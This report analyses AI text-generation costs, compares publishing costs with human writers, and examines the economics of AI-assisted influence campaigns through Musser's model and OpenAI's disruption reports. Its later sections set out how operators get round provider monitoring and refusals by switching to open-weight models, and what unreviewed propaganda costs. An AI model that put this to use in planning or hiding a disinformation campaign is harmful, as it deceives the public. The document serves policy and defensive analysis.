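Epoch AI has not repeated the study for gaming cards. Its newer estimates cover open models of any size, including those that need a large server. These models trailed closed ones by four months on average between January and May 2026, and by six to seven months in cybersecurity skills in October. Models that fit on a gaming card must lag at least as far behind on the same tests, since the best open model of any size is at least as good as the best small one.

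Results for individual models suggest that the lag is still under a year on general tests. Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026) reported in April that Qwen3.5 27B had matched GPT-5 at its medium reasoning setting, eight months after OpenAI released GPT-5. Both scored 42, while the best closed models scored 57.

At a conference in 2026, Ahmad Osman predicted that by late 2027 a 32-gigabyte card would run a model as capable as GLM-5.2, an open model with 753 billion parameters (AI Engineer, 2026). On one index, this took only until August 2026, when a model with 27 billion parameters came within one point of GLM-5.2, according to *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* (Willison, 2026).

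The small models are much weaker at remembering facts. On an Artificial Analysis test that deducts points for wrong answers, Qwen3.5 27B scored −42 and GPT-5 scored −10. More reasoning does not close this gap, because a model with fewer parameters has less room to store facts.

People who already own the hardware benefit from each new model release at no extra cost. Hugging Face's *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* tracks the best open model that runs on a MacBook Pro with 128 gigabytes of memory. The best model's score rose 4.7-fold between May 2024 and May 2026. This is a real improvement on unchanged hardware, but it doesn't support the article's claim that intelligence doubled every 10.7 months, because the score comes from an index whose points have no natural unit.

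### Does bulk text need the best model?

For most routine text, the gap in quality between a leading model and one that runs on a gaming card does not matter. Epoch AI's data includes scores from LM Arena, where voters compare two models' answers side by side. In August 2025, GPT-5 scored 1,461 and Qwen3 30B, which fits on a gaming card, scored 1,382. Under the site's Elo system, a 79-point lead means that voters should prefer GPT-5's answer about 61 percent of the time and the small model's answer the other 39 percent. Readers of a website see only one version, so they have no second answer to compare it with.

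These votes are about chatbot answers, so they are imperfect evidence of how well models write articles. People also can't always tell whether an answer is true, and small models make more factual errors. A publisher can reduce the errors by putting source material in the prompt, so the model rewrites facts instead of recalling them. Someone who doesn't care about accuracy can skip this step.

Bulk producers can also turn reasoning off. In Artificial Analysis' tests, Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, scored 39 with reasoning and 32 without it, but it used 5.5 times as many tokens with reasoning. Without reasoning, the same card could write several times as many simple articles. The best models are worth their price for hard research or programming, where one mistake can spoil the result.

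### Who pays for the free models?

Everyone who runs downloaded weights depends on a developer that paid to train the model and chose to release it. *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (Gordon, 2026) reports that Moonshot's investors include Alibaba and Tencent and that the company raised \$2 billion in May 2026. Its recurring revenue was a little over \$200 million a year. Such investors may eventually want a larger return than free downloads provide.

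Some developers already release only part of their work. Alibaba published a small Qwen 4 model but sells the flagship, Qwen4-Max, only through its API (Faisal, 2026, *Alibaba Open-Sources Qwen4-35B-A3B, the First Open Qwen 4 Model*). Governments could also interfere. According to Gordon, American officials have discussed ways to make Chinese open models less appealing, perhaps by encouraging American ones.

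Ending the release of open models completely would require many separate decisions. Artificial Analysis' *Vergleich kleiner KI-Modelle mit offenen Gewichten (4B-40B)*, a December 2026 comparison of small open models, lists eight developers in its top twelve places, including Alibaba, Meta, Google and the Institute of Foundation Models in Abu Dhabi. If one of them stopped releasing models, users could switch to another's. Many governments could also afford to train a new model like DeepSeek-V3.

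If every developer stopped releasing open models, the lag behind closed models would grow by about a month each month, so a four-month gap would become 28 months after two years. The old models would also lack information about later events unless users trained them further or supplied the news in their prompts.

Existing copies would keep working, because a downloaded model is a file and running it requires no contact with the developer. Alibaba cannot withdraw permission to use Qwen4-35B-A3B, because the Apache 2.0 licence is irrevocable. Other people could also keep improving old models. For example, the small model that tripled Kimi K3's speed for a single user came from a company called Inferact, not from Kimi K3's developer, Moonshot.

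Storing a model costs far less than running it. Kimi K3 fits on a single 2-terabyte drive, and anyone who saves it now can run it later, when the hardware is cheaper.

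## What would a very large volume of text cost?

At November 2026 prices, text as long as the English Wikipedia costs about \$3,600 from one of the cheapest commercial models and \$285,000 from one of the best. These figures cover only generating the text, so a publisher that also gives the model source documents, throws away bad drafts and has someone read the rest will pay much more.

### The full bill

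full bill = *N* ÷ *k* × (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price) + checking

Here *N* is the number of texts the publisher wants and *k* is the share of drafts it keeps. If it keeps one draft in four, *k* is 0.25 and it pays for four drafts per text. Output tokens include any reasoning tokens. The cost of checking is the number of texts a person reads, times the hours spent on each, times the hourly wage.

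The table applies the formula at three price levels. The low price is GPT-6 Luna's, at \$0.10 per million input tokens and \$0.50 per million output tokens. The middle price is GPT-6.2 Sol's, at \$2 and \$10. OpenAI and Anthropic both charge the top price, \$8 and \$40, for GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 respectively.

The newspaper in the table is hypothetical and publishes 100 articles of 750 words every day. The encyclopedia's length is Wikipedia's count of 5,125,583,368 words in its English articles on 1 March 2026, an average of 717 per article. Each text is assumed to start from a 200-token prompt, with no reasoning by the model, no discarded drafts and no checking.

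| Volume | Words | Output tokens | Low | Middle | Top |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A daily newspaper for a year | 27 million | 37 million | \$19 | \$380 | \$1,520 |
| The length of the English Wikipedia | 5.1 billion | 6.8 billion | \$3,560 | \$71,200 | \$285,000 |
| A million 1,000-word articles | 1 billion | 1.3 billion | \$690 | \$13,700 | \$54,900 |

A publisher that can wait eight hours for its text gets 40 percent off Luna's price, which brings the encyclopedia down to about \$2,100. One with its own busy server could pay less. In *The Reasoning Tax*, Wani, Dholakia and Ellison (2026) of Lenovo, which sells servers, ran the open model Gemma 4 26B-A4B on eight B300 chips at 94,000 tokens a second, fast enough to write the length of the English Wikipedia in 20 hours. They put the cost at 6.7 cents per million tokens, or about \$460 for the whole text, if the owner keeps the server busy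 for five years.

### Sources, rejected drafts and searches

At all three price levels, an input token costs a fifth as much as an output token. Reading a 5,000-word source document therefore costs about as much as writing a 1,000-word article. If each of the million articles draws on its own 10,000-token document, the bill rises to about two and a half times its original size, or \$1,700 at the low price and \$135,000 at the top.

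Reusing one document for many articles is far cheaper than using a new one each time. OpenAI charges a twentieth of the normal input price for cached text on its GPT-6.2 models, so the input charge for the 10,000 tokens on Astra drops from 8 cents to 0.4 cents after the first request. A site that rewrites a different story each time doesn't get this discount. Very long prompts can also cost extra. For the first GPT-6 models, OpenAI doubled the input price and raised the output price by half for prompts it classed as long.

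A publisher pays for the drafts it rejects as well as those it keeps. Sol costs a quarter as much as Astra, so a publisher can generate four drafts with Sol and keep the best for the price of one from Astra. Using Sol to judge four million drafts, with a 100-token verdict on each, would add about \$15,000, compared with \$1.3 million for a person paid \$20 an hour who spent a minute on each.

Automated fact-checking costs more than the writing. OpenAI charges \$10 per thousand web searches, plus the normal input price for the text they return. Ten searches per article would cost 10 cents, about 145 times the cost of writing the article with Luna. On two of its older models, OpenAI bills a fixed 8,000 tokens per search. At that rate, reading the results would add 0.8 cents per article with Luna and 64 cents with Astra. Checking a million articles this way would cost about \$108,000 with Luna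 and \$740,000 with Astra.

### The cost of hidden reasoning

Reasoning tokens are harder to budget for, because the buyer pays for them without knowing how many the model will write. Wani, Dholakia and Ellison tried to measure when they are worth the money. They collected 151 results from 27 model configurations on seven benchmarks, mostly using token counts and late-May 2026 prices from Artificial Analysis. They compared reasoning models with non-reasoning ones, from the same family where possible. Their score divides the gain in accuracy, in percentage points, by the growth in tokens. A model that gains five points by writing five times as many tokens scores 1, which they treat as breaking even.

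In the median reasoning run, reasoning tokens made up 94.7 percent of the cost, making the run about 19 times as expensive as it would have been without them. Whether the reasoning was worth its cost depended more on the type of task than on its difficulty. Competition mathematics, programming and following detailed instructions all scored above 1 on average. Two tests that rely heavily on knowledge scored poorly, since reasoning can't supply facts the model never learned.

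Buyers can choose the level of reasoning effort for many models. Dividing the published change in accuracy between two levels by its score gives the growth in tokens from the lower level to the higher one.

| Type of task | Model and change in effort | Growth in tokens | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | GPT-5.2, medium to extra high | 2.3 times | +2.3 points |
| Programming | GPT-5.2, medium to extra high | 3.3 times | −0.5 points |
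| General knowledge | GPT-5.2, medium to extra high | 5.9 times | +1.5 points |
| Graduate-level science | DeepSeek V4 Pro, high to maximum | 2.7 times | −1.7 points |
| Expert questions in many fields | DeepSeek V4 Pro, high to maximum | 1.6 times | +2.4 points |

The scores also imply that, on general knowledge, GPT-5.2 wrote roughly 3 times as many tokens at medium effort as with reasoning off, and roughly 20 times as many at extra-high effort.

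None of the seven benchmarks involves writing an article. Many of their questions need only a short answer, so reasoning accounts for nearly all the cost. In a 1,000-word article, the same amount of reasoning would be a smaller share. Wani and colleagues list summarising and formatting among the tasks that gain little from reasoning, which suggests that a publisher rewriting press releases can turn it off. But instruction following is probably the closest of their tests to carrying out a writer's brief, and there reasoning was worth its cost on average. Their break-even point is also only a convention. When an article costs less than a tenth of a cent, a small gain in accuracy could easily be worth ten times the tokens.

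Models also reason at length about ordinary language. *The Embedder's Dilemma* (2026) reports token counts for a large set of text-processing tasks. Gemini 3 Flash wrote about eight reasoning tokens per answer token, and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote about five. Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models* (2025) found that reasoning models used hundreds of tokens on average to answer questions such as what the capital of Australia is. Most open-weight models used about four times as many tokens on these questions as the most token-efficient closed models, which can cancel out a lower price per token.

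A buyer who leaves the effort setting blank usually still pays for reasoning. In *The Price of Thinking*, Moon (2026) checked the defaults of several models. GPT-5.6 used medium effort. Anthropic's documentation gave high effort as the default for Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Fable 5. Fable 5 also rejected a request to turn reasoning off.

Moon also recorded the cost of each call in July 2026, using 30 competition mathematics problems whose answers are whole numbers below 1,000. The average was 2.3 cents for GPT-5.6 Terra, 7 cents for Sonnet 5 at its default setting and 22 cents for Fable 5. Half of the Fable 5 calls cost less than about 10 cents, but one cost \$1.99. A publisher planning a million requests should run a trial batch and budget from the average, because a typical request can cost much less than that. It should also test more than one model, because ranking models by list price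 gave the wrong order of actual cost in about a third of 336 comparisons, according to earlier research that Moon cites.

*Exstill* (2026), a paper on chip design, cites DeepSeek's tests of V4.1 Flash, in which raising the effort setting from 25 to 100 increased average accuracy on eight reasoning benchmarks from 67.1 to 76.3 percent and used about 2.5 times as many output tokens.

### When a person checks the text

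At an assumed wage of \$20 an hour, one minute of a person's time costs 33 cents. With the 200-token prompt, a minute of checking costs more than all the tokens unless the model writes more than:

- 667,000 output tokens per article at the low price;
- 33,000 at the middle price;
- 8,300 at the top price.

A 1,000-word article has about 1,330 visible tokens. The top model would have to generate about six tokens for every visible one before its tokens cost more than the minute, and the cheapest model would have to generate about 500. Heavy reasoning on an expensive model can reach six, but no ordinary article would reach 500.

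A minute isn't long enough to read 1,000 words, let alone check them. Pew Research Center (2026) estimates that one person would need about 38 years to read every article in the English Wikipedia, which works out at 250 words a minute, day and night. At that speed, paying someone to read costs \$1,000 per million tokens, 25 times the price of generating them with the top models. Reading the whole encyclopedia would take about 170 full-time readers a year and cost \$6.8 million.

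The next table builds up the bill for a million 1,000-word articles. Each row includes the costs in the rows above it.

| What the publisher pays for | Low | Middle | Top |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing from a short prompt | \$690 | \$13,700 | \$54,900 |
| A separate 10,000-token source for each article | \$1,700 | \$33,700 | \$135,000 |
| Four reasoning tokens for each visible one | \$4,400 | \$87,100 | \$348,000 |
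| Two drafts for each one kept | \$8,700 | \$174,000 | \$697,000 |
| Ten web searches for each article kept | \$117,000 | \$434,000 | \$1.4 million |
| A person reading each article kept, for four minutes | \$1.5 million | \$1.8 million | \$2.8 million |

The best models cost 80 times as much as the cheapest in the top row, but less than twice as much in the bottom row. A publisher that reads everything it prints has little reason to choose a cheaper model, especially if a better one leaves fewer mistakes to correct. The price of tokens matters much more to a publisher that reads none of its text.

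The bottom row also assumes that software picks the better of the two drafts. If a person reads both, the labour cost doubles to \$2.7 million. Reading one article in a hundred would cost \$13,000 and would show how often the model makes mistakes, but most mistakes would still reach readers.

### What people charge for the same number of words

Pay for writing varies enormously, so the rates here are illustrative. Suppose a content mill (a company that orders large numbers of cheap articles) pays 1 cent a word, ordinary commercial copy costs 10 cents a word, and professional journalism costs 50 cents a word.

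| Volume | Content mill | Commercial copy | Professional journalism |
|---|---|---|---|
| A daily newspaper for a year | \$270,000 | \$2.7 million | \$14 million |
| The length of the English Wikipedia | \$51 million | \$510 million | \$2.6 billion |
| A million 1,000-word articles | \$10 million | \$100 million | \$500 million |

A content mill's 1,000-word article would cost \$10. A model's version would cost 5.5 cents at the top price with a short prompt, or \$1.44 with sources, reasoning, rejected drafts and searches included. At the low price, it would cost 0.07 cents or 12 cents. The comparison leaves out human checking for both, since a careful client would also read the content mill's work.

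Correcting the text can cancel the saving. Half an hour of editing at \$20 an hour costs \$10, which is what the content mill charges for the whole article. A client who needs accurate articles may therefore save nothing by using a model that produces plausible but unreliable ones. If the alternative is commercial copy at \$100 an article, an editor could spend almost five hours on the model's draft before the saving disappeared.

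Comparing costs by length is misleading for journalism, because much of what a newspaper pays for happens before anyone writes, when a reporter sits through a court hearing or persuades an official to talk. A model can turn the reporter's notes into an article for a few cents, but it can't report what happened at last night's council meeting unless someone who was there provides an account or has already published one. The \$1,520 in the first table would buy a year's worth of newspaper-length articles, but none of the reporting behind them. A model could therefore replace a newspaper that mainly rewrites agency stories much more easily than one that breaks its own stories.

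Wikipedia's length is also a poor measure of its worth. Volunteers took almost 25 years to write the first five billion words, and they added another 292 million in 2025. Luna could write that year's additions for about \$200. But the volunteers also argue over sources, update old articles and remove errors. Wikipedia's statistics show an average of 20.5 revisions per page. A generated encyclopedia would start without that work, and its publisher would have to find people willing to do it.

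The Wikipedia edition in Cebuano, a language of the Philippines, shows that a program can produce a large volume of text without making it good. It is the second-largest Wikipedia by number of articles. Most were written by Lsjbot, a program run by the Swedish contributor Sverker Johansson, and they are mainly very short entries on species and places. In October 2023 the English edition's database was more than ten times as large as the Cebuano one. Lsjbot has been inactive since 2020, and volunteers are now deleting its low-quality articles.

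## When is a model cheaper than paid writers in an influence campaign?

An influence campaign is an organised attempt to sway public opinion while hiding who is behind it. Many campaigns post comments in bulk from fake social media accounts, and for years the organisers paid people to write them. In *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, Musser (2023) calculated that a model is cheaper, on average, when at least a quarter of its drafts are good enough to post. Most of the cost of using a model is the wages of the people who check its drafts, so cheaper tokens have changed the result very little since 2023.

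### What a post costs with and without a model

If people write everything, the cost is simple:

human post = *w* ÷ *L*

Here *w* is the hourly wage and *L* is the number of posts a writer produces in an hour. Musser took both from press reports about two Russian organisations: the Internet Research Agency, which tried to influence the 2016 American election, and Cyber Front Z, a later group that appears to be linked to it. Staff at the agency had to write five or six tweets an hour, while Cyber Front Z expected 20 to 25 comments.

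With a model, staff write the prompts, read the drafts and post the good ones, perhaps after a light edit:

reviewed post = (*w* ÷ *αL* + *IC*) ÷ *p*

The speed-up *α* is how many times faster a person can prompt for and check a draft than write a post. With an *α* of 6, someone who writes 15 posts an hour can get through 90 drafts an hour. *IC* is the inference cost of one draft, and *p* is the share of drafts that are usable. Dividing by *p* adds the cost of the rejected drafts.

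| Symbol | Range | Where the range comes from |
|---|---|---|
| *w* | \$1.41–\$9.53 an hour | Russian job advertisements and press reports, 2014–2022 |
| *L* | 5–25 posts an hour | The same organisations' quotas |
| *α* | 2–10 | Studies of programmers using AI suggestions |
| *IC* | \$0.0006–\$0.024 per draft | 2023 API prices for 40 tokens, with an allowance for running one's own model |
| *p* | 0–1 | Left open |

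Nobody outside these operations knows where in the ranges the true values lie, so Musser drew random values for all of them except *p*, repeated this 10,000 times and looked at the spread of results. On these ranges, a human post costs between 6 cents and \$1.91, with an average of 44 cents. Checking a draft costs an average of 8.9 cents, and generating it 1.2 cents. If three-quarters of the drafts are usable, a reviewed post costs 13.5 cents, about 70 percent less than the average human one.

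Setting the two costs equal gives the break-even point:

*p* = 1 ÷ *α* + *IC* × *L* ÷ *w*

The second term is small, so the rule is roughly that if checking is four times as fast as writing, one draft in four has to be usable. Musser's main results are:

| Question | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| What share of drafts must be usable for the model to break even? | 25% | 12–51% |
| How much does a model save over 10 million posts if 75% of drafts are usable? | \$3 million | \$430,000–\$9.4 million |
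| How many posts justify training a model from scratch for \$4.6 million? | 410 million | 82 million–1.1 billion |

The intervals are wide and reflect only the ranges Musser chose. The break-even point depends mostly on *α*, which is also the least well-supported number because it comes from a study of programmers. They accepted a quarter of an AI's suggestions and became 6 percent more efficient overall, which implies an *α* of 4.26. Checking a 30-word comment is probably easier than checking code, but finding a discussion to join takes the same time whether a person or a model writes the comment.

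The assumption that 75 percent of drafts are usable seems reasonable even for 2023. Musser cites an experiment in which GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, wrote 18 articles meant to repeat the claims of real propaganda, and only two failed to do so. Repeating the claims is a low standard, but Musser's cost model also requires little of a "usable" draft.

A campaign of ten million posts is large, though a few states have exceeded that. Musser estimates from the sizes of Twitter's data files on fake accounts that, by December 2021, accounts linked to Serbia had posted about 17 million tweets in total, those linked to Saudi Arabia about the same number, and those linked to Turkey 15 million. Russia's total was about 5 million and China's 3.9 million. Twitter released these data only occasionally, so the real numbers are probably higher. Some of the posts were crudely automated, such as verses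 from the Quran, and a model would have saved little money on those.

### Is it worth training a model for propaganda?

The estimate of 410 million posts comes from comparing two ways to get a private model. The operator can fine-tune an open-weight model for \$600, after which 85 percent of its drafts are usable, or spend \$4.6 million, an estimate of what GPT-3 cost to train, on a model whose drafts are all usable. The \$4.6 million model saves less than 2 cents per post because the only work it removes is reading a few bad drafts.

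One well-known study put the Chinese government's output of fabricated comments at about 448 million a year, so a single country might pass the threshold. But Musser notes that many separate offices write those comments, and none of them would earn back the cost of training on its own. The savings would also depend on nobody releasing a better free model in the meantime. If 95 percent of an open model's drafts were usable, the threshold would rise to about 1.4 billion posts. Since a final training run like DeepSeek-V3's costs over \$5 million, saving money on posts is a poor reason for a government to train its own model.

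Fine-tuning is much easier to justify. Musser compares the \$600 private model with an equally good model accessed through an API, where each draft has a 0.1 percent chance of leading the provider to detect the misuse. The private model becomes cheaper after about 130,000 posts (interval 38,000 to 420,000).

### What 2026 prices change

In 2023 GPT-4 cost \$60 per million tokens, so 10 million posts of 40 tokens each cost \$24,000. The same posts cost \$200 with GPT-6 Luna, at \$0.50 per million output tokens. A separate 200-token prompt for each post would add \$200.

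This 120-fold fall hardly affects a campaign that checks its drafts, because wages already made up nearly nine-tenths of the cost of a reviewed post in 2023. With inference nearly free, the saving at *p* = 0.75 rises from about 70 to about 73 percent, and the break-even point falls from 25 to 20 percent of drafts.

Once tokens are almost free, the formula for the saving becomes very short:

saving = 1 − 1 ÷ (*αp*)

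The wage cancels out, so it doesn't matter for the percentage that Musser's wages are old and Russian. A campaign with better-paid staff saves more dollars but the same share of its writing costs. That share depends only on how quickly people can check drafts and how many they have to reject:

| Speed-up from checking (*α*) | 25% usable | 50% usable | 75% usable | 100% usable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
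| 2 | Costs twice as much | 0% | 33% | 50% |
| 6 | 33% | 67% | 78% | 83% |
| 10 | 60% | 80% | 87% | 90% |

A campaign can save far more by removing the reviewer. For 10 million posts at Musser's average wages and 2026 token prices, the three methods compare as follows:

| Method | Staff | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| People write every post | \$4.4 million | None |
| A model drafts and people check, with 75% of drafts usable | \$1.2 million | About \$270 |
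| A model posts without anyone checking | None | \$200 |

The \$200 covers only the text. Someone still has to choose the topics and run the accounts. Without a reviewer, the unusable drafts also go out, which would be 2.5 million of the 10 million posts if 75 percent are usable. Musser thinks this could be acceptable when the aim is only to distract people from a subject, because the quality of any one post matters little. It is riskier for an account that poses as a particular person. In April 2023, networks of Twitter accounts posted ChatGPT's standard refusal message, presumably because nobody had read it first.

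Posting without human review would have cost \$24,000 in 2023, about half a percent of what human writers would have charged. An operator who still paid reviewers then did so for quality, so a price of \$200 gives that operator little new reason to stop. Better models could matter more than cheaper ones because they reduce the number of bad posts that get published.

### Why monitoring adds little to the cost

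A company that sells access to its model can look for misuse and close the accounts responsible. Musser assumes that each draft has a probability *λ* of leading to detection, and that each detection costs the operator *P*, the value of half an hour to two hours of staff time (\$6.84 on average). Monitoring therefore adds *λP* ÷ *p* to the cost of each usable post.

If 75 percent of drafts are usable, a detection rate of 0.1 percent would add about \$91,000 to the cost of a campaign of 10 million posts, and a rate of 1 percent would add about \$910,000. At around 4 percent (interval 0.9 to 12 percent), the model would no longer save money compared with human writers. A provider would find such rates hard to reach. Musser, who worked at CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, says in a summary for the centre that detecting 10 percent of outputs would be extremely difficult in practice.

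These figures assume that human writers are the only alternative. If the operator can also download an open-weight model, monitoring can raise costs only until switching becomes cheaper. The most it can add to each post is:

(*w* ÷ *αL* + *IC*) × (1 ÷ *p*₂ − 1 ÷ *p*₁)

Here *p*₁ is the share of the monitored model's drafts that are usable, and *p*₂ is the same share for the open model. Suppose these are 75 and 70 percent. A thousand usable posts then take about 1,333 drafts from the monitored model and 1,429 from the open one. At Musser's averages, generating and checking the extra 95 drafts costs \$9.60. Over 10 million posts, perfect monitoring could add at most about \$96,000 to the cost of a campaign that saves \$3 million by using a model, and it would add nothing if both models had the same usable share.

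Musser's paper gives a much higher maximum for this case, \$740,000, with an interval of \$44,000 to \$3.0 million. This looks like an error, because the paper's formula gives at most \$930,000 even when every variable takes its most expensive value, so the interval can't reach \$3.0 million. The paper also says that monitoring would add less than \$250,000 if the open model were 90 percent as good as the monitored one and both produced usable drafts more than half the time. That claim does fit the formula. The lower figure strengthens Musser's conclusion.

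A provider can also train its model to refuse harmful requests, which lowers *p*₁ and may make an open model the better choice from the start. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a case that fits this prediction. In October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. About two weeks later, the same user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. Investigators found matching hashtags and cartoons online that did not appear to come from OpenAI's models. The user's other reports mentioned running the Chinese open-weight models DeepSeek and Qwen locally. The refusal apparently delayed the campaign by a couple of weeks at most.

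Operators also move between closed models. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), an operation that Anthropic exposed in 2025 was run by a group that OpenAI had already banned under the name "A2Z".

Monitoring can still do serious damage by exposing the whole campaign. Musser's penalty of \$6.84 covers the time lost when a provider closes an account, but some operators have much more to lose. In October 2026 OpenAI revealed that Russian operatives had been running a fake research centre in Latin America. They had used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to their superiors, and those reports showed investigators the entire operation. If exposure destroyed a front organisation worth \$100,000, even a one-in-10,000 chance of exposure per draft would add an expected \$10 to the cost of each draft, over 20 times the cost of a human-written post.

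An operator who cared only about cost would respond by using an open model, so the limit in the formula would still hold, but real operators do not always do this. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of accounts, probably Chinese, that used ChatGPT to write posts attacking American technology policy, although capable Chinese models were free to download. OpenAI could not tell why. Musser suggests that propagandists may prefer whatever is easiest to start using, even when it makes no economic sense. Monitoring works best against operators who choose models this way.

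### What operators have used models for

Musser assumes that operators want a great many posts, which is true of some operators. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy (2025) reviewed nine campaigns in *Cheap Tricks*, a report for Graphika, a company that investigates online influence operations. They found that AI had let campaigns produce more content faster, but quality stayed low. CopyCop, a Russian operation, set up more than 200 websites in 2025, many of them posing as news outlets or political organisations. It used models to rewrite and translate articles from real news organisations, and sometimes published its instructions to the model along with the article. Falsos Amigos, a network that was very likely Chinese, used 11 websites and 16 social media accounts to spread machine-written summaries and translations of stories from Chinese state television.

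Lower costs also seem to help firms that sell such campaigns. In January 2023, Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues predicted in *Forecasting potential misuses of language models for disinformation campaigns* that models would bring in new actors and give an advantage to propagandists for hire who automated their writing. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy describe X accounts that posted both for and against China, as well as for Russia, the Iranian opposition and India's ruling party, and conclude that a commercial firm was probably serving several clients at once. One of the Chinese groups that OpenAI reported in June 2026 probably worked for a private technology company with provincial governments as clients. But these cases don't prove that cheap text created the business, because governments were paying private firms for this work well before ChatGPT. Musser cites public contracts worth at least \$60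 million between January 2019 and November 2020.

In several of the more elaborate operations, the model wrote only a small part of what the public saw. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts that published a "sovereignty index" favourable to Russia. The operators used ChatGPT to write social media posts promoting the institute's website. The site's articles came from elsewhere, and 34 of the 36 that OpenAI checked were copies of existing work, some credited to the wrong author. Copying articles is even cheaper than generating them when an operator only needs to make a website look full.

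Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that local employees did much of the research and writing at the Russian research centre in Latin America, apparently without knowing that they worked for Russians. The centre was part of an operation that OpenAI calls "Dark Clark", whose operatives also used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), such fakes made up a minority of the operatives' AI use.

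The Chinese operation behind the campaign against Takaichi also remained labour-intensive. The user's reports described hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts, alongside the locally run models. These are one participant's claims to superiors, who may have wanted to hear large numbers, but OpenAI found online activity that matched some of the claims. If they are roughly accurate, the operation still needed a large workforce despite having free models.

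### Did audiences grow?

OpenAI rates campaigns on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6. A category 1 campaign stays on one platform and reaches nobody beyond its own accounts. A category 2 campaign uses several platforms but still doesn't reach real communities. A category 3 campaign reaches several communities on several platforms, and a category 4 campaign gets into mainstream media.

| Date of report | Operation | Main use of the model | Rating |
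|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Five operations from several countries | Articles, comments and translation, mixed with human work | None above 2 |
| February 2026 | "Fish Food", linked to the Russian network Rybar | Comments and translation | High 3 |
| February 2026 | "Trolling Stone", about a court case in Argentina | Short news articles and comments | Low 4 |
| February 2026 | "No Bell", a Russian operation in Africa | Commentary articles and posts | Low 4 |
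| June 2026 | Two Chinese groups targeting the United States | Short comments in bulk, cartoons | 1 |
| August 2026 | International Burke Institute | Promotional posts | Low 3 |
| October 2026 | "Bogus Bylines", from Iran | Polishing articles and pitches, comments | 4 |
| October 2026 | "Dark Clark", from Russia | Internal reports, some fake documents | 5 |

The 2024 ratings come from OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations*, which found no meaningful increase in those campaigns' audiences from using OpenAI's services. The highest ratings have risen since then. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*, describes the two October operations as the first high-impact campaigns OpenAI has reported, although the company had already placed two others at the low end of category 4 in February.

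The campaigns with the highest ratings earned them with a few well-chosen fakes rather than by posting more. During protests in Bolivia, Dark Clark spread a fake recording of a supposed water company employee saying that the government was about to cut off supplies to La Paz, and the government had to deny it. The operatives also claimed to have tricked schools in Peru into holding events about a controversial Ukrainian nationalist. A Polish news site picked up the story, and a member of the European Parliament responded. Writing the text for these fakes would have cost very little with or without a model.

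The operators of Bogus Bylines invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish their articles and pitch them to editors. Between July 2025 and October 2026, about a dozen small and medium-sized outlets, one of which had almost 2 million Facebook followers, published or republished nearly 100 of these articles. The operators also generated batches of comments in English and Persian, which drew few likes, views or replies. Even the articles often got little response from readers, according to Johnson. OpenAI found more generally that planting stories in established outlets reached more people than posting from fake accounts.

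The clearest evidence on what attracts an audience comes from Fish Food. One user generated seven tweets with a single prompt, and investigators found six of them on X, each posted by a different account. The most viewed tweet had over 150,000 views and came from an account with more than 600,000 followers, while the least viewed had 57 views and came from an account with 827. Since the same model wrote both tweets from the same instructions, the difference in followers is the most likely explanation for the difference in views. This is only one batch, and the tweets were not identical, but wording is unlikely to explain a 2,600-fold difference.

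Bulk posting has mostly attracted few readers. OpenAI (2025) looked again at a Russian operation called "Stop News" and found that the main X account of one of its brands had 172 followers and no post with more than four retweets. In the campaign against Takaichi, the most-viewed cartoon that OpenAI found on the art site Pixiv had 108 views, and no video on one YouTube channel had more than four views. The operators themselves reported that platforms removed almost 200 of their accounts within days.

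Shadow Play, a network of at least 30 YouTube channels, published more than 4,500 pro-China videos with AI-generated voices and collected 120 million views and 730,000 subscribers. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy still count it as a failure to win real engagement, because some videos had no comments and others had comments that looked fake. But many people watch videos without commenting, so some of the views may well have been real.

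CopyCop's reach is also disputed. Its posts received minimal engagement, but the French agency that tracks foreign online interference reported that the operation had already achieved very high visibility. Both can be correct if journalists and officials drew attention to stories that few people had shared.

All this evidence comes from campaigns that were caught, and those may be the careless ones. OpenAI can see only people who use its services, and it learned about the Chinese operation's local models because one participant used ChatGPT to edit reports. A skilled group that did all its work on downloaded models, the option Musser's calculation supports, would be missing from this evidence unless a platform or an outside researcher noticed its posts. A leak from GoLaxy, a Chinese company, suggests that some groups at least want to run large campaigns with messages tailored to each person.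 By November 2025, Graphika had seen no convincing evidence of such a campaign in operation.

### What if accounts and distribution cost more than writing?

Musser's calculation covers only the cost of producing text. Musser acknowledges that maintaining a large network of fake accounts often costs more than writing the posts. Ben Nimmo of OpenAI made a similar point in 2024, saying that AI helps with volume and translation but doesn't solve the main problem, which is distribution (KQED, *OpenAI thwarts influence operations by Russia, China and Israel*).

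A small extension of the model shows how much this matters. If a campaign spends *r* dollars on accounts, distribution and everything else for each dollar it used to spend on writing, a saving on writing has to be divided by 1 + *r* to give the saving on the whole campaign. With nearly free tokens and 75 percent of drafts usable, the results are:

| Other costs for each dollar of human writing | Saving on the whole campaign, with a reviewer | Saving without a reviewer |
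|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 73% | Almost 100% |
| \$1 | 37% | 50% |
| \$4 | 15% | 20% |
| \$9 | 7% | 10% |

If distribution costs nine times as much as writing, a model that wrote perfectly for free would reduce a campaign's total cost by only a tenth. The model is still cheaper than paid writers, but the saving may be too small to make an unaffordable campaign affordable.

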